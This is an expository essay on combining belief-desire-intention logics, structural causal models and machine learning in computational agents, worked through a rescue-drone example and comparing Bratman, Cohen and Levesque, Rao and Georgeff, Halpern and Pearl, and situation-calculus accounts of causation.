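# Combining belief, intention and causal models in computational agents that learn from data

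## What beliefs, intentions, causal models and learning each contribute

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve something. Researchers describe such systems in two vocabularies that developed mostly separately. Philosophers and logicians describe an agent's beliefs (what it takes to be true, rightly or wrongly), its goals (states of affairs it wants, which may conflict) and its intentions (goals or plans it has committed to). In machine learning, an agent is a function containing numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the function does well on data. Causal models, which represent what depends on what and what an intervention would change, are connected to both vocabularies.

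An agent that combined these elements would hold explicit beliefs and intentions, predict the effects of its actions, and still learn much of what it knows from data. Most of the difficulty lies in connecting these parts. A trained network consists of numerical parameters, none of which is labelled as a "belief" or "goal".

### A drone with two routes

Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, devised a small rescue scenario that makes the parts easy to tell apart. A drone must fly from its base to a destination through one of two intermediate points, here called the ridge and the valley. There is a thunderstorm over the ridge, which a controller knows about but the drone at first does not. The drone's main goal is to reach the destination eventually, and its less important goal is to visit the ridge on the way. It may fly to a place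 as long as it does not know of a thunderstorm there. In the original story, the controller tells the drone about the storm and asks it to go by the valley. The drone gives up the ridge visit, which has become impossible, and reaches the destination by the valley.

The drone could have its own storm detector, a program trained on past camera images that takes a picture of the sky over the ridge and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In Rostamigiv and Khan's logic, whatever an agent knows is true. But a detector makes mistakes, so a drone that relies on one has beliefs rather than knowledge. It may avoid a clear ridge or fly into a storm.

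### Intentions as a way to stop deliberating

The theory of intention behind most agent programs of this kind comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he rejects the view, which he attributes to Robert Audi and Monroe Beardsley among others, that an intention is just a combination of certain desires and beliefs. The drone helps show why. If both routes are clear and equally long, its desires and beliefs don't favor either one, but it still has to choose. Once it has settled on the valley, it can move on to other questions, such as how much battery to keep for the valley's headwind. An agent can also reasonably want two incompatible things, but it would be a mistake to intend both.

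On Bratman's account, an intention commits an agent in its conduct and reasoning. If the agent still has the intention when the time comes and nothing interferes, it will normally act on it, or at least try. Until then, the agent treats the matter as settled, looks for ways to carry out the intention, and stops considering options it believes are incompatible with it.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons for a rational agent to commit to intentions that restrict its later choices. The agent has limited resources, and it needs to coordinate. A drone with ten sites to visit can order them in 3,628,800 ways, but if it has committed to starting at the clinic, it only has to consider the 362,880 orders that begin there. Commitment also makes coordination possible, because a ground crew can wait for the drone in the valley only if the drone doesn't change its plan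 to go there.

*Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the idea into a program design in which a major function of the agent's plans is to limit how much further practical reasoning it must do. According to an overview of early agent designs (under the heading *Bratman, Israel and Pollack*), the resulting architecture, IRMA, has a library of plans and explicit representations of beliefs, desires and intentions. It also has several processes, including a reasoner about the world and an analyser that works out which plans might achieve the current intentions.

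An agent that does not reconsider will sometimes carry on with a plan it should have dropped. Bratman replies that people often fail to reconsider out of habit, without deciding anything, and that we should judge the habit largely by its consequences over many cases. This reply invites the objection that J. J. C. Smart made against some utilitarians, whom he accused of "rule-worship" for keeping to a generally good rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good. Bratman restricts his proposal to block this objection.

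A more recent challenge comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes choices and revises its estimates when the outcomes differ from what it expected. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), an abstract for a June 2026 conference, uses this picture to dispute two of Bratman's claims: that forming an intention precedes planning and ends deliberation, and that it turns the agent from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. If an agent keeps revising how much each outcome is worth, it is hard to say when it stops deliberating about ends. This is a fair objection to Bratman's theory as a description of how minds work, but a weaker one to the engineering case for intentions. A trained policy can decide quickly in flight because the heavy computation took place during training, and the ground crew still needs to know where the drone is going, however it chose its destination.

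### Once round the BDI cycle

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data and consults them when it chooses plans. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described these as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states, respectively. In this report, "the drone believes there is a storm over the ridge" means only that the drone's belief base contains the entry *storm(ridge)*.

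*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the cycle as a chain of functions. The first is sensing, in which the camera takes a picture and the detector outputs, say, 0.92. A belief revision function then combines this percept with the existing beliefs into a set without contradictions, so *storm(ridge)* replaces *clear(ridge)*. Some rule has to turn 0.92 into a yes-or-no entry, and a programmer might set a threshold at 0.8. Next, an option generation function uses the new beliefs and the current intentions to produce desires, which here are to reach the destination and to visit the ridge first. A filter keeps the desires that are achievable given the beliefs and consistent with one another. It removes the ridge visit, and reaching the destination becomes the drone's intention.

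The drone still needs a plan. In most BDI systems, a programmer writes the plans in advance and gives each one a trigger and a context condition, a test on beliefs that must hold before the agent may adopt the plan. The ridge and valley plans require that *storm(ridge)* and *storm(valley)*, respectively, be absent from the belief base. Only the valley plan meets its condition, so the drone adopts it and carries out the first step, taking off. The cycle then starts again with a new picture.

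The drone chooses a plan only when it needs one, so its choice reflects its latest beliefs, which makes the scheme fairly robust when the weather changes. But the drone selects plans from a library and cannot work out new ones. If storms sat over both the ridge and the valley, it would stay on the ground, even if a safe third route existed.

### What would change if something else changed

The BDI drone relies on a causal fact that it does not represent. The programmer who wrote the ridge plan's context condition knew that storms bring drones down, but the program contains only the test. A structural causal model represents such facts explicitly. It consists of variables, an equation for each variable stating how its direct causes determine it, and a probability distribution over background conditions that the model does not explain.

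Three variables are enough for the detector and the route. Let $S$ be 1 if there is a storm over the ridge, $A$ be 1 if the detector raises an alarm, and $R$ be the route. The numbers are invented:

- $S = U_S$, where the background condition $U_S$ is 1 with probability 0.2.
- $A = S$ if $U_A = 0$, and $A = 1 - S$ if $U_A = 1$. Here $U_A$ stands for a detector error, which has probability 0.1 and is independent of the weather.
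- $R$ = valley if $A = 1$, and $R$ = ridge if $A = 0$.

Suppose someone hears the alarm. Alarms occur with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, and storms account for 0.18 of that, so the probability of a storm given an alarm is $0.18 / 0.26$, or about 0.69. Now suppose a technician presses a test button that forces the alarm on. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. We model it by replacing the equation for $A$ with $A = 1$ and leaving the other equations unchanged, which is usually written $do(A = 1)$. The drone then takes the valley every time, but the probability of a storm is still 0.2, because pressing the button does not affect the weather and the forced alarm is not evidence about it.

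Data on how often alarms and storms occur together would not be enough to show this, because a model in which alarms caused storms could reproduce exactly the same frequencies but would give the wrong answer about the button.

The model can also answer questions about a single flight, such as what would have happened if the alarm had failed on a day when there was a storm, the alarm went off and the drone took the valley. If we keep that day's storm and set $A$ to 0, the third equation implies that the drone would have taken the ridge. Such questions lead to the study of actual causes, the events that brought about a specific outcome on a given occasion.

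The three equations describe the drone from outside, as an engineer might. The drone could also have its own causal model, in which the route and the weather determine whether it arrives. This would be part of its world model, which represents how the environment changes and responds to actions. The drone could then infer that it should avoid the ridge in a storm, even if no programmer had anticipated this. The two models can be wrong independently, so an engineer's model of the drone may be accurate even if the drone's model of the weather is not.

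### What it means to fit something to data

The detector is a predictor, and the usual way to obtain one is supervised learning. People collect $n$ images $x_i$ and label each with $y_i$, which is 1 for a storm and 0 for clear sky. A network with adjustable weights $\theta$ outputs a probability $p_\theta(x_i)$ for each image, and a cost function scores the outputs against the labels. A common choice is

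$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_\theta(x_i))\,\big].$$

With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 for a real storm adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a confident mistake, such as an output of 0.01, adds about 4.6. An optimiser changes the weights step by step to reduce the sum.

An agent can also learn its whole policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies rewards and the optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over many trial flights. Suppose that arriving by the ridge gives a reward of 10, arriving by the slower valley gives 5, a crash gives −100, and any storm over the ridge causes a crash. After an alarm, the ridge route gives an average reward of about −66. Without an alarm, the chance of a storm is $0.02/0.74$, under 3 per cent, and the average is about 7. The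 best policy is to take the valley after an alarm and the ridge otherwise. The programmer wrote this rule by hand for the BDI drone, but here the drone would learn it through training.

The two drones may fly identically, but they differ internally. Agiollo and Omicini call models that work purely through numerical weights *subsymbolic*. A subsymbolic policy that works directly from camera images need not contain an entry that reads *storm(ridge)*, and it may not respond to storms at all. If the storms in the training data mostly came in the late afternoon, a policy that avoids the ridge in dim light would have scored nearly as well as one that avoids it in storms. To tell these two policies apart, one has to intervene, for instance by darkening a picture of a clear sky and seeing which way the drone turns.

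### The argument from capability

One argument for adding explicit beliefs and intentions to a trained policy that can already fly the drone by itself is that learning alone cannot do enough. Lorini (2024) made this argument in a May position paper, *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication*. Lorini granted that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, answered complex questions impressively, but argued that solving problems unlike those met in training requires inference, planning and decision-making, which "cannot be fully acquired through statistical learning or reinforcement learning". In Lorini's view, evolution had wired these abilities into humans, while machines would have to get them from the tools of symbolic AI (logical solvers, planners and formal verification methods).

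Lorini applied the argument to conversational agents and argued that they need formal logic for four capacities: communicating towards a goal, reasoning about the other person's mind, giving satisfactory explanations, and taking legal and moral norms into account. In one example, an assistant called Rob wants Ann to stop driving to work. Rob believes that Ann cares mainly about money, so it tells her how much more the car costs than the bike. To do this, Rob needs a goal, a belief about Ann, and an expectation about what the remark will cause her to do. Lorini thought the agent would still have to learn part of its model of Ann, because people do not reveal all their attitudes and their biases are hard to write down as rules.

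The weakest step in Lorini's argument is the one about evolution. Evolution, like training, keeps whatever works. If evolution could produce a creature that reasons, a further argument is needed to show that training could not produce a machine that reasons. Lorini offered neither a theorem nor an experiment to show this.

Since then, trained systems have gone well past the limit that Lorini described. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the company had written out its results in full in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann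 Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. Nobody had a proof of the hypothesis to put in a training set, so these systems can help solve problems that they did not meet in training.

Someone who sides with Lorini could reply that Alpöge supplied a good deal of expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of reactions, mentions months of repeated, expert-guided work. But it contrasts this with several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, so expert guidance can't fully explain the achievement. Lorini's defender could also reply that Lean is itself symbolic AI, which would make the achievement a hybrid one. This has some merit, but a proof checker accepts or rejects steps and does not choose the lemmas or plan the argument. Planning was among the things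 that Lorini thought had to be built in.

The best reply is that a proof in number theory tests hardly any of Lorini's four capacities. It gives no evidence about whether a trained system can model Ann's preferences or respect a norm against manipulating her, which would need separate tests. But it was the general claim about reasoning that was supposed to show logic is indispensable, and that claim is no longer a good reason to build explicit beliefs and intentions into an agent.

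### The argument from inspectability

Even if the trained policy flies as well as any drone with a belief base, the people responsible for it will still want to know why it flew to the valley. Rostamigiv and Khan argue that systems with explicit representations of knowledge might explain such choices better than purely learned ones. In their scenario, one can explain the drone's visit to the valley by its action of flying there, then by the intention behind that action, and then by the controller's request, which caused the intention. A person can look up each of these. The support is modest so far, because Rostamigiv and Khan work through only one example, without a learned system for comparison and without any users. They also rely on a black-box module to link each action to the intention behind it, which is the link one would most like to check.

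Agiollo and Omicini complain of "eliminativism" among developers who build agents around language models and increasingly leave out beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary. An eliminativist might say that a system's reasons hardly matter if its output can be checked, and that the Riemann proof is about the best example of this. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory,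 never to accept a false proof.

All of this establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not make the proof intelligible, and the communities look forward to work that explains its new ideas. Rubinstein's machine checks finished without errors on 21 November. The next day, Rubinstein's draft of a readable account was 265 pages long, and it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements without proving any of them outright. By contrast, Torres reports that a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

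Even a finished and readable account would explain only why the theorem holds, not why Claude tried one construction rather than another. This does little harm in mathematics, since a proof's correctness depends on the proof alone. It matters more with the drone, because nobody has a vetted formal statement of what counts as a good flight, and a safe arrival is poor evidence about the next trip. If the drone took the valley because of the storm, it will probably act sensibly tomorrow, but if it took the valley because the light was dim, it may fly into a storm at noon, when the light is bright.

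In such cases, people need an inspectable reason for an action, made up of a belief, a goal and a causal expectation that a person can read and can check by seeing whether changing them changes the action. Reading the reason is not enough. For example, two drones might both record *storm(ridge)* and both take the valley. The first consults its belief base when it chooses a plan. The second has a trained policy that steers by the camera image and writes the entry into a log for the operator. Their records look the same, and if the second drone could also explain itself in fluent English, as Lorini hoped conversational agents would, its explanation would sound just as good. If someone deletes *storm(ridge)* from both before they choose a route, the first drone heads for the ridge while the second still takes the valley.

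## Logics that treat intention as a basic attitude

Deleting *storm(ridge)* changes the route of a drone that consults its belief base. But the BDI cycle does not specify what else the drone should believe or intend, or when it may give up an intention. BDI logics are meant to specify this with definitions and axioms. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed one of the two most influential, and Rao and Georgeff the other. The two logics treat belief in the same way but differ on what an intention is.

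### Belief as truth in every accessible world

A possible world is a complete way things might be. Each world $w$ comes with a set $B(w)$ of worlds compatible with what the agent believes at $w$, which logicians call the accessible worlds. The agent believes a statement $\varphi$ if it is true in all of them:

$$w \models \mathrm{Bel}\,\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \in B(w).$$

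Before the controller calls, some of the drone's accessible worlds have a storm over the ridge and others have a clear sky, so it believes neither. The controller's message removes the clear-sky worlds, and the drone now believes there is a storm. If the controller is mistaken, the actual world is no longer accessible, and the drone has a false belief.

The standard logic of belief, KD45, adds three conditions, set out in *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015). The first is that the set of accessible worlds is never empty, so the agent never believes both $\varphi$ and its negation. The other two concern how accessible worlds relate to one another. They ensure that if the agent believes $\varphi$, it believes that it does, and if it doesn't believe $\varphi$, it believes that it doesn't. The definition of belief itself also implies that an agent believes every logical consequence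 of its beliefs, however remote, because a consequence of $\varphi$ is true in every world where $\varphi$ is. This idealisation may be tolerable for belief, but it causes most of the trouble with intention.

### Cohen and Levesque: a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) defines intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising because Bratman had argued against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires.

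In this logic a world is a single line of events with one future, and an agent that is unsure about the future has several such lines in $B(w)$. It prefers some of them, and $\mathrm{Pref}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in every preferred world. With $F$ for "at some point from now on", $G$ for "at every point from now on" and $U$ for "until", Meyer and colleagues give the definition in a slightly simplified form:

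$$\mathrm{AGoal}\,\varphi = \mathrm{Pref}\,F\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Bel}\,\neg\varphi$$

$$\mathrm{PGoal}\,\varphi = \mathrm{AGoal}\,\varphi \wedge \big(\mathrm{AGoal}\,\varphi \;\,U\;\, (\mathrm{Bel}\,\varphi \vee \mathrm{Bel}\,G\neg\varphi)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Intend}\,\varphi = \mathrm{PGoal}\,\varphi \wedge \mathrm{Bel}\,F\,\exists\alpha\,\mathrm{Happ}_{\alpha}\,\varphi$$

A drone has an *achievement goal* of visiting a ridge if it visits the ridge in every future it prefers and believes it hasn't done so yet. The goal is *persistent* if the drone will keep it until it believes either that it has visited the ridge or that it never will. The drone *intends* to visit the ridge if it has this persistent goal and believes that some action of its own will achieve it.

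Cohen and Levesque's original definition also lets an agent drop an intention based on an unspecified condition $\psi$. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall. Another student then opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has a reason to. The condition handles this case, but general results are hard to derive from it because $\psi$ can be anything.

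The definition also makes intention depend partly on the future. Suppose the drone has the ridge visit as a goal at nine o'clock and drops it for no reason at ten. By the definition, the drone did not intend the visit even at nine. This is awkward for anyone who wants to inspect the drone's reasons, because a complete record of its state at nine would not show whether it had the intention.

### Rao and Georgeff: a third relation over branching time

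*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude, like belief. Each possible world is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches are the choices open to the agent, so a single tree contains both routes an agent could take, while uncertainty about the weather requires several trees. A statement about the future is *optional* if it holds on at least one path from the present and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them.

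Goals and intentions have their own sets of accessible worlds, $G(w)$ and $I(w)$, alongside $B(w)$. (This $G$ is unrelated to the temporal operator above.) The agent intends $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every world in $I(w)$. This definition does not refer to beliefs or goals. A separate requirement, *strong realism*, is that every belief-accessible tree must contain a goal-accessible tree as a part, and every goal-accessible tree must contain an intention-accessible one. In the drone example, the belief tree has branches through the ridge, through the valley and back to base. The goal tree keeps the branches that reach the destination, and the intention tree keeps only the valley branch.

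In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can have a goal only if it believes it has some way of achieving it. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, almost the reverse holds. The worlds an agent prefers are all among those it believes possible, so it prefers whatever it believes to be true. A drone that believes the sun will rise therefore prefers that it will, which Rao and Georgeff regard as overcommitment.

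### Three ways to be committed

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the rules for keeping an intention are separate axioms, so a designer can choose among them. They share the form

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi) \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\big(\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\;U\;X\big),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $X$ is the condition that releases the agent:

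| Commitment | Release condition $X$ |
|---|---|
| Blind | The agent believes $\varphi$ |
| Single-minded | The agent believes $\varphi$, or no longer believes that $\varphi$ is an option |
| Open-minded | The agent believes $\varphi$, or no longer has $\varphi$ as a goal |

Suppose a single-minded drone intends to visit the ridge, and the controller reports a storm there that will last all day. The drone may not fly where it knows of a storm, so none of the trees consistent with its beliefs now has a branch on which it visits the ridge. Its commitment therefore no longer requires it to keep the intention. Under strong realism, it even has to drop it, because an agent that intends something must believe it to be an option.

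A blindly committed drone would drop the intention only if it believed it had visited the ridge. As long as it has the intention, strong realism requires it to believe that the ridge is reachable, so it cannot believe the controller. An open-minded drone could give up the visit even in clear weather if it stopped wanting to go. Neither logic ranks goals by importance, but later logics of prioritised goals in the situation calculus do.

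The two theories give different results when the drone is unsure whether it can make the visit. Suppose the controller says that the storm may or may not clear. Some of the drone's belief-accessible trees then have a branch through the ridge and others have none. The single-minded drone no longer believes that the visit is an option, so it drops the intention. Cohen and Levesque's release condition is the belief that the visit will never happen, so their drone can keep the persistent goal. It no longer intends the visit, though, because it isn't sure that it will get there. In both theories the result is the same whether the chance of clearing is 5 or 95 per cent, and this matters when the drone's beliefs come from a noisy detector.

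Rao and Georgeff proved that an agent blindly committed to achieving $\varphi$ will eventually believe it has achieved $\varphi$. Such an agent either comes to believe $\varphi$ or keeps the intention forever, and another axiom rules out the second case by requiring every intention to end at some time. They concede that this result is less useful than one would like, since the proof never uses the axiom that connects intending an action with doing it. In a better theorem, a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and doesn't lose the relevant beliefs along the way. If its beliefs are also true, it will actually succeed. A drone with a fallible storm detector does not meet the condition that its beliefs are true.

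Branching time also helps with the puzzle of Little Nell, a girl in mortal danger. A rescuer intends to save her, is confident of success, concludes that she will be safe, and therefore drops the intention. A logic with only one future needs careful design to avoid this absurdity. In Rao and Georgeff's trees, the rescuer can believe that there is a way to save her without believing that she will be safe, because on other branches she is not.

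### Why the patient seems to intend the pain

Cohen and Levesque's standard example of a side effect is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. Such cases are hard to represent with an ordinary modal operator, one that means "true in all accessible worlds". If $I$ is such an operator for intention and $\varphi$ logically entails $\psi$, then $I\varphi$ entails $I\psi$.

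1. The implication $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ is true in every world, so it is true in every intention-accessible world. This gives $I(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)$.
2. If $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ and $\varphi$ are both true in a world, so is $\psi$. Hence $I(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)$ and $I\varphi$ together give $I\psi$.
3. So an agent that intends $\varphi$ also intends $\psi$.

A drone that intends to reach the destination thus intends to either reach the destination or crash into a lake. It also intends every logical truth, including that the storm will either clear or not clear.

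The dentist case is different because a filling does not logically entail pain; the patient only believes that the two go together. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the worlds an agent prefers are all compatible with her beliefs, so the pain occurs in every future the patient prefers. Since she is not in pain yet, the pain is an achievement goal. The logic avoids the conclusion that she intends the pain only if this goal is not persistent. If at some point she thinks that an anaesthetic might work, the goal can lapse before she believes that she is in pain or never will be, and it then does not count as persistent.

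Meyer and colleagues report that, in this logic, intending $\varphi$ and believing that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ does not entail intending $\psi$. Rao and Georgeff object that the problem remains if the agent never stops believing in the connection. Both are right. The patient who comes to hope for an anaesthetic is a counterexample, which is enough to make the principle invalid. But it is not unusual for a patient to be certain of the pain throughout, and the logic then wrongly implies that the patient intends the pain.

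Rao and Georgeff's own logic handles the patient who is certain that having her tooth filled will hurt. Strong realism requires every belief-accessible tree to contain a goal-accessible one, but it allows other goal and intention trees that fit inside no belief-accessible tree. In one of these, the tooth is filled without pain. Since pain does not occur in every intention-accessible world, she does not intend it, however firmly and permanently she believes that it will come.

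This blocks the inference without explaining why it fails. The patient's intentions now include a world she considers impossible, but only because the modeller added it. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff also concede that this logic captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. The thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something one believes one won't do, but not to intend something without believing that one will do it.

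They acknowledge that the three-step derivation is still valid in their logic. They mention a different semantics that would partly solve this problem but would lose the rules behind steps 1 and 2. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, concluded more radically that this whole family of logics is the wrong way to represent intention.

### Intentions finer than possible worlds

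Even a logic that avoided all these entailments could treat two statements as interchangeable if they are true in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue against this in *Hyperintensional Intention*. In one of their examples, a customer asks a ticket clerk for the train with service number (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves platform 2 at 13:00, but intends only to sell a ticket for that service number, not to settle the time or platform.

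Khaitovich and Özgün therefore add the agent's decision problem to the semantics. A function $f$ gives the problem that the agent is working on in each world, and a function $s$ gives, for each statement, the problems that it would at least partly solve. If $R(w)$ is the set of worlds in which the agent's intentions at $w$ are satisfied, then

$$w \models I\alpha \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \alpha \text{ is true throughout } R(w) \text{ and } f(w) \in s(\alpha).$$

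Their countermodel to closure under equivalence has a single world and also works for the drone. Suppose a village fills the valley, so the drone takes the valley ($p$) exactly when it flies over the village ($q$). Let $a$ be the problem of which route to take, $b$ the problem of how much noise to make over the village, and $c$ the two combined. Set $s(p) = \{a, c\}$ and $s(q) = \{b, c\}$. If $p$ and $q$ are both true and the drone is working on $a$, it intends to take the valley but does not intend to fly over the village.

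The logic still has some useful principles. An agent's intentions are consistent, an agent that intends two things intends both together, and it intends the necessary consequences of its intentions that are relevant to its problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that the principles derivable from them are exactly those that hold in every model of the logic. Rao and Georgeff did not attempt a completeness proof in their 1991 paper.

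The approach has trouble when the drone does think about the village. Suppose it works on $c$, weighs the noise, and takes the valley anyway. Since $c$ is in $s(q)$, it intends to fly over the village. Counting only quiet routes as solutions does not avoid this, because the semantics sets $s(\neg q) = s(q)$, so if sparing the village helps to solve a problem, disturbing it does too. A drone would therefore intend the disturbance if it considered the villagers and reluctantly disturbed them, but not if it never thought about them. Khaitovich and Özgün want intention to depend on what the agent takes to be under its control, which might help to separate accepting an outcome from aiming at it, but they leave the formal account of control to future work.

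They also lack much of what the older logics offered. There is no belief operator, so a necessity operator has to represent what the patient knows about the pain. The logic covers only one agent and excludes intentions about intentions. It also does not describe how intentions change over time, so it has no counterpart to the three commitment strategies.

### Do these logics resist learning?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that BDI frameworks and related logics usually take intention to be primitive and "do not easily integrate statistical learning". They conclude that such frameworks are unsuitable for assessing the intentions of machine-learning systems.

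The complaint that intention is treated as primitive applies to Rao and Georgeff, who consider this a virtue of their theory. Ward and colleagues cite Cohen and Levesque as an example, but the complaint does not apply to them, because they define intention in terms of other attitudes. Their definition still relies on a primitive set of preferred worlds, which does little to help someone determine whether a trained network intends something.

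For the complaint about learning, Ward and colleagues cite *BDI logics for BDI architectures* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2017), but its abstract lists three unsolved problems, none of which is statistical learning. First, BDI logics and BDI programs evolved separately, and "neither fertilized the other". Second, few logics deal with the revision of intentions or with conflicting desires, and no logical account of intention is generally accepted. Third, few publications connect intention with planning, action and belief revision, fields to which Herzig and colleagues want closer ties. The paper does support a related claim, that the logics have had little influence on working programs.

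Rao and Georgeff (1995) had already made this complaint in *BDI Agents*. They wrote that theories and implementations had proceeded "with little or no connection between them", and set out to connect them. Some later work narrowed the gap. Meyer and colleagues report that Hindriks and others established an almost perfect match between Cohen and Levesque's logic and the programming language GOAL. The main exception is that GOAL cannot express the persistence of intentions, which is central to the theory because it defines intention by persistence. Meyer and colleagues think that another logic, KARO, comes closer to something a computer could run. A KARO agent has an agenda of actions and cannot remove an action that it still intends, so the logic can express commitment without referring to an unlimited future.

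A defender of BDI can say that its logics were meant to specify agents, not to diagnose trained networks. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) offer their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. A specification can require a drone to drop an impossible intention whether its beliefs come from a programmer or a neural network. Agiollo and Omicini survey systems that put learned models into every part of the BDI cycle, and count dozens of new frameworks a year. Their survey is good evidence against the complaint if it concerns BDI programs, but weaker evidence if it concerns the logics, because a network can feed a program's belief base without any change to the axioms.

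*Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) adds probabilities and payoffs to the logic's possible worlds and shows how to convert decision trees into such worlds. For a drone that has just heard the alarm, the storm and the clear sky become two worlds with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31, and each world contains both routes as branches. The valley has the higher average payoff, so the drone chooses it, and its intention-accessible worlds keep only that branch. A trained detector could supply the 0.69, so the logic has been able to use learned numbers since 1991, although the conversion does not show how to learn them.

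Neither logic answers Ward and colleagues' conclusion about assessing trained systems. Applying either one to a network requires knowing which worlds are accessible to the network, and neither includes a procedure for finding this out from its weights or behaviour. Ward and colleagues' causal definition at least suggests an experiment, in which one guarantees an outcome by other means and checks whether the system still acts as before.

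## Logics that trace the causes of beliefs and intentions

The logics of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff can express that a drone intends to fly through a valley, but not what caused that intention. To express that, a logic needs a precise definition of an actual cause. Philosophers and computer scientists first developed such definitions for outcomes like fires and broken bottles, and some logics now apply them to an agent's knowledge and intentions.

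### When a backup cause is waiting

The simplest definition is the but-for test, which counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to David Hume and calls the test perhaps the most widely used one in injury law. It fails in a well-known example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and her throw therefore doesn't count as a cause under the test.

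Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by running it with some other facts changed. In their definition, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ in a structural causal model if three conditions hold:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. One can divide the model's variables into a causal path, which includes $X$, and the rest, and choose values for the rest so that (a) $\varphi$ fails if $X$ changes too, and (b) $\varphi$ still holds if $X$ keeps its actual value. Part (b) must hold even if only some of the other variables take their chosen values and some variables on the path return to their actual ones.
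3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the first two conditions.

Suppose the model has variables for the two throws, for whose rock hits the bottle, and for whether it breaks. To test Suzy's throw, we set Billy's throw to "no". The bottle now breaks exactly if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set Suzy's to "no". The bottle then breaks only if Billy throws, which satisfies part (a). But part (b) requires the bottle to break even when the variable for Billy's hit returns to its actual value, which is "no". If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle doesn't break, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

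In a cruder model, with variables only for the throws and the bottle, both throws would count as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model describes the world better.

In the storm detector example, the causes depend heavily on the choice of model. If a real storm set off the alarm, the storm was a cause of the drone's choice of the valley. If the alarm was false, the definition implies that the clear sky caused the detour, because a detector that errs reports the opposite of the weather. The error cannot be a cause, because the model treats it as a background condition and only variables with their own equations can be causes. An engineer who wants to blame the detector must first represent the error as a variable with its own equation.

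Halpern allows probabilities over background conditions and over entire causal models, and uses them to define blame in terms of what an agent believes. In his example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has full responsibility for the death and the others have none. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10, which is his expected responsibility given what he knows.

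### Causes as actions in a history

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that structural models lack temporal reasoning and don't distinguish actions from their effects. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, argue that researchers have built most definitions of causation based on these models around a few textbook examples, and that the definitions still have problems after several revisions.

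The alternative they favour uses the situation calculus, a logical language in which every change results from a named action. A situation is the history of actions so far. $S_0$ is the initial situation, and $do(a, s)$ is the situation after action $a$ is performed in $s$. One set of axioms states when each action is possible, and another states exactly which actions make each changeable property true or false. In *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022), for example, a drone can fly from one place to another if it is at the first place and in the air, a route connects the two, and it does not know of a storm at the second.

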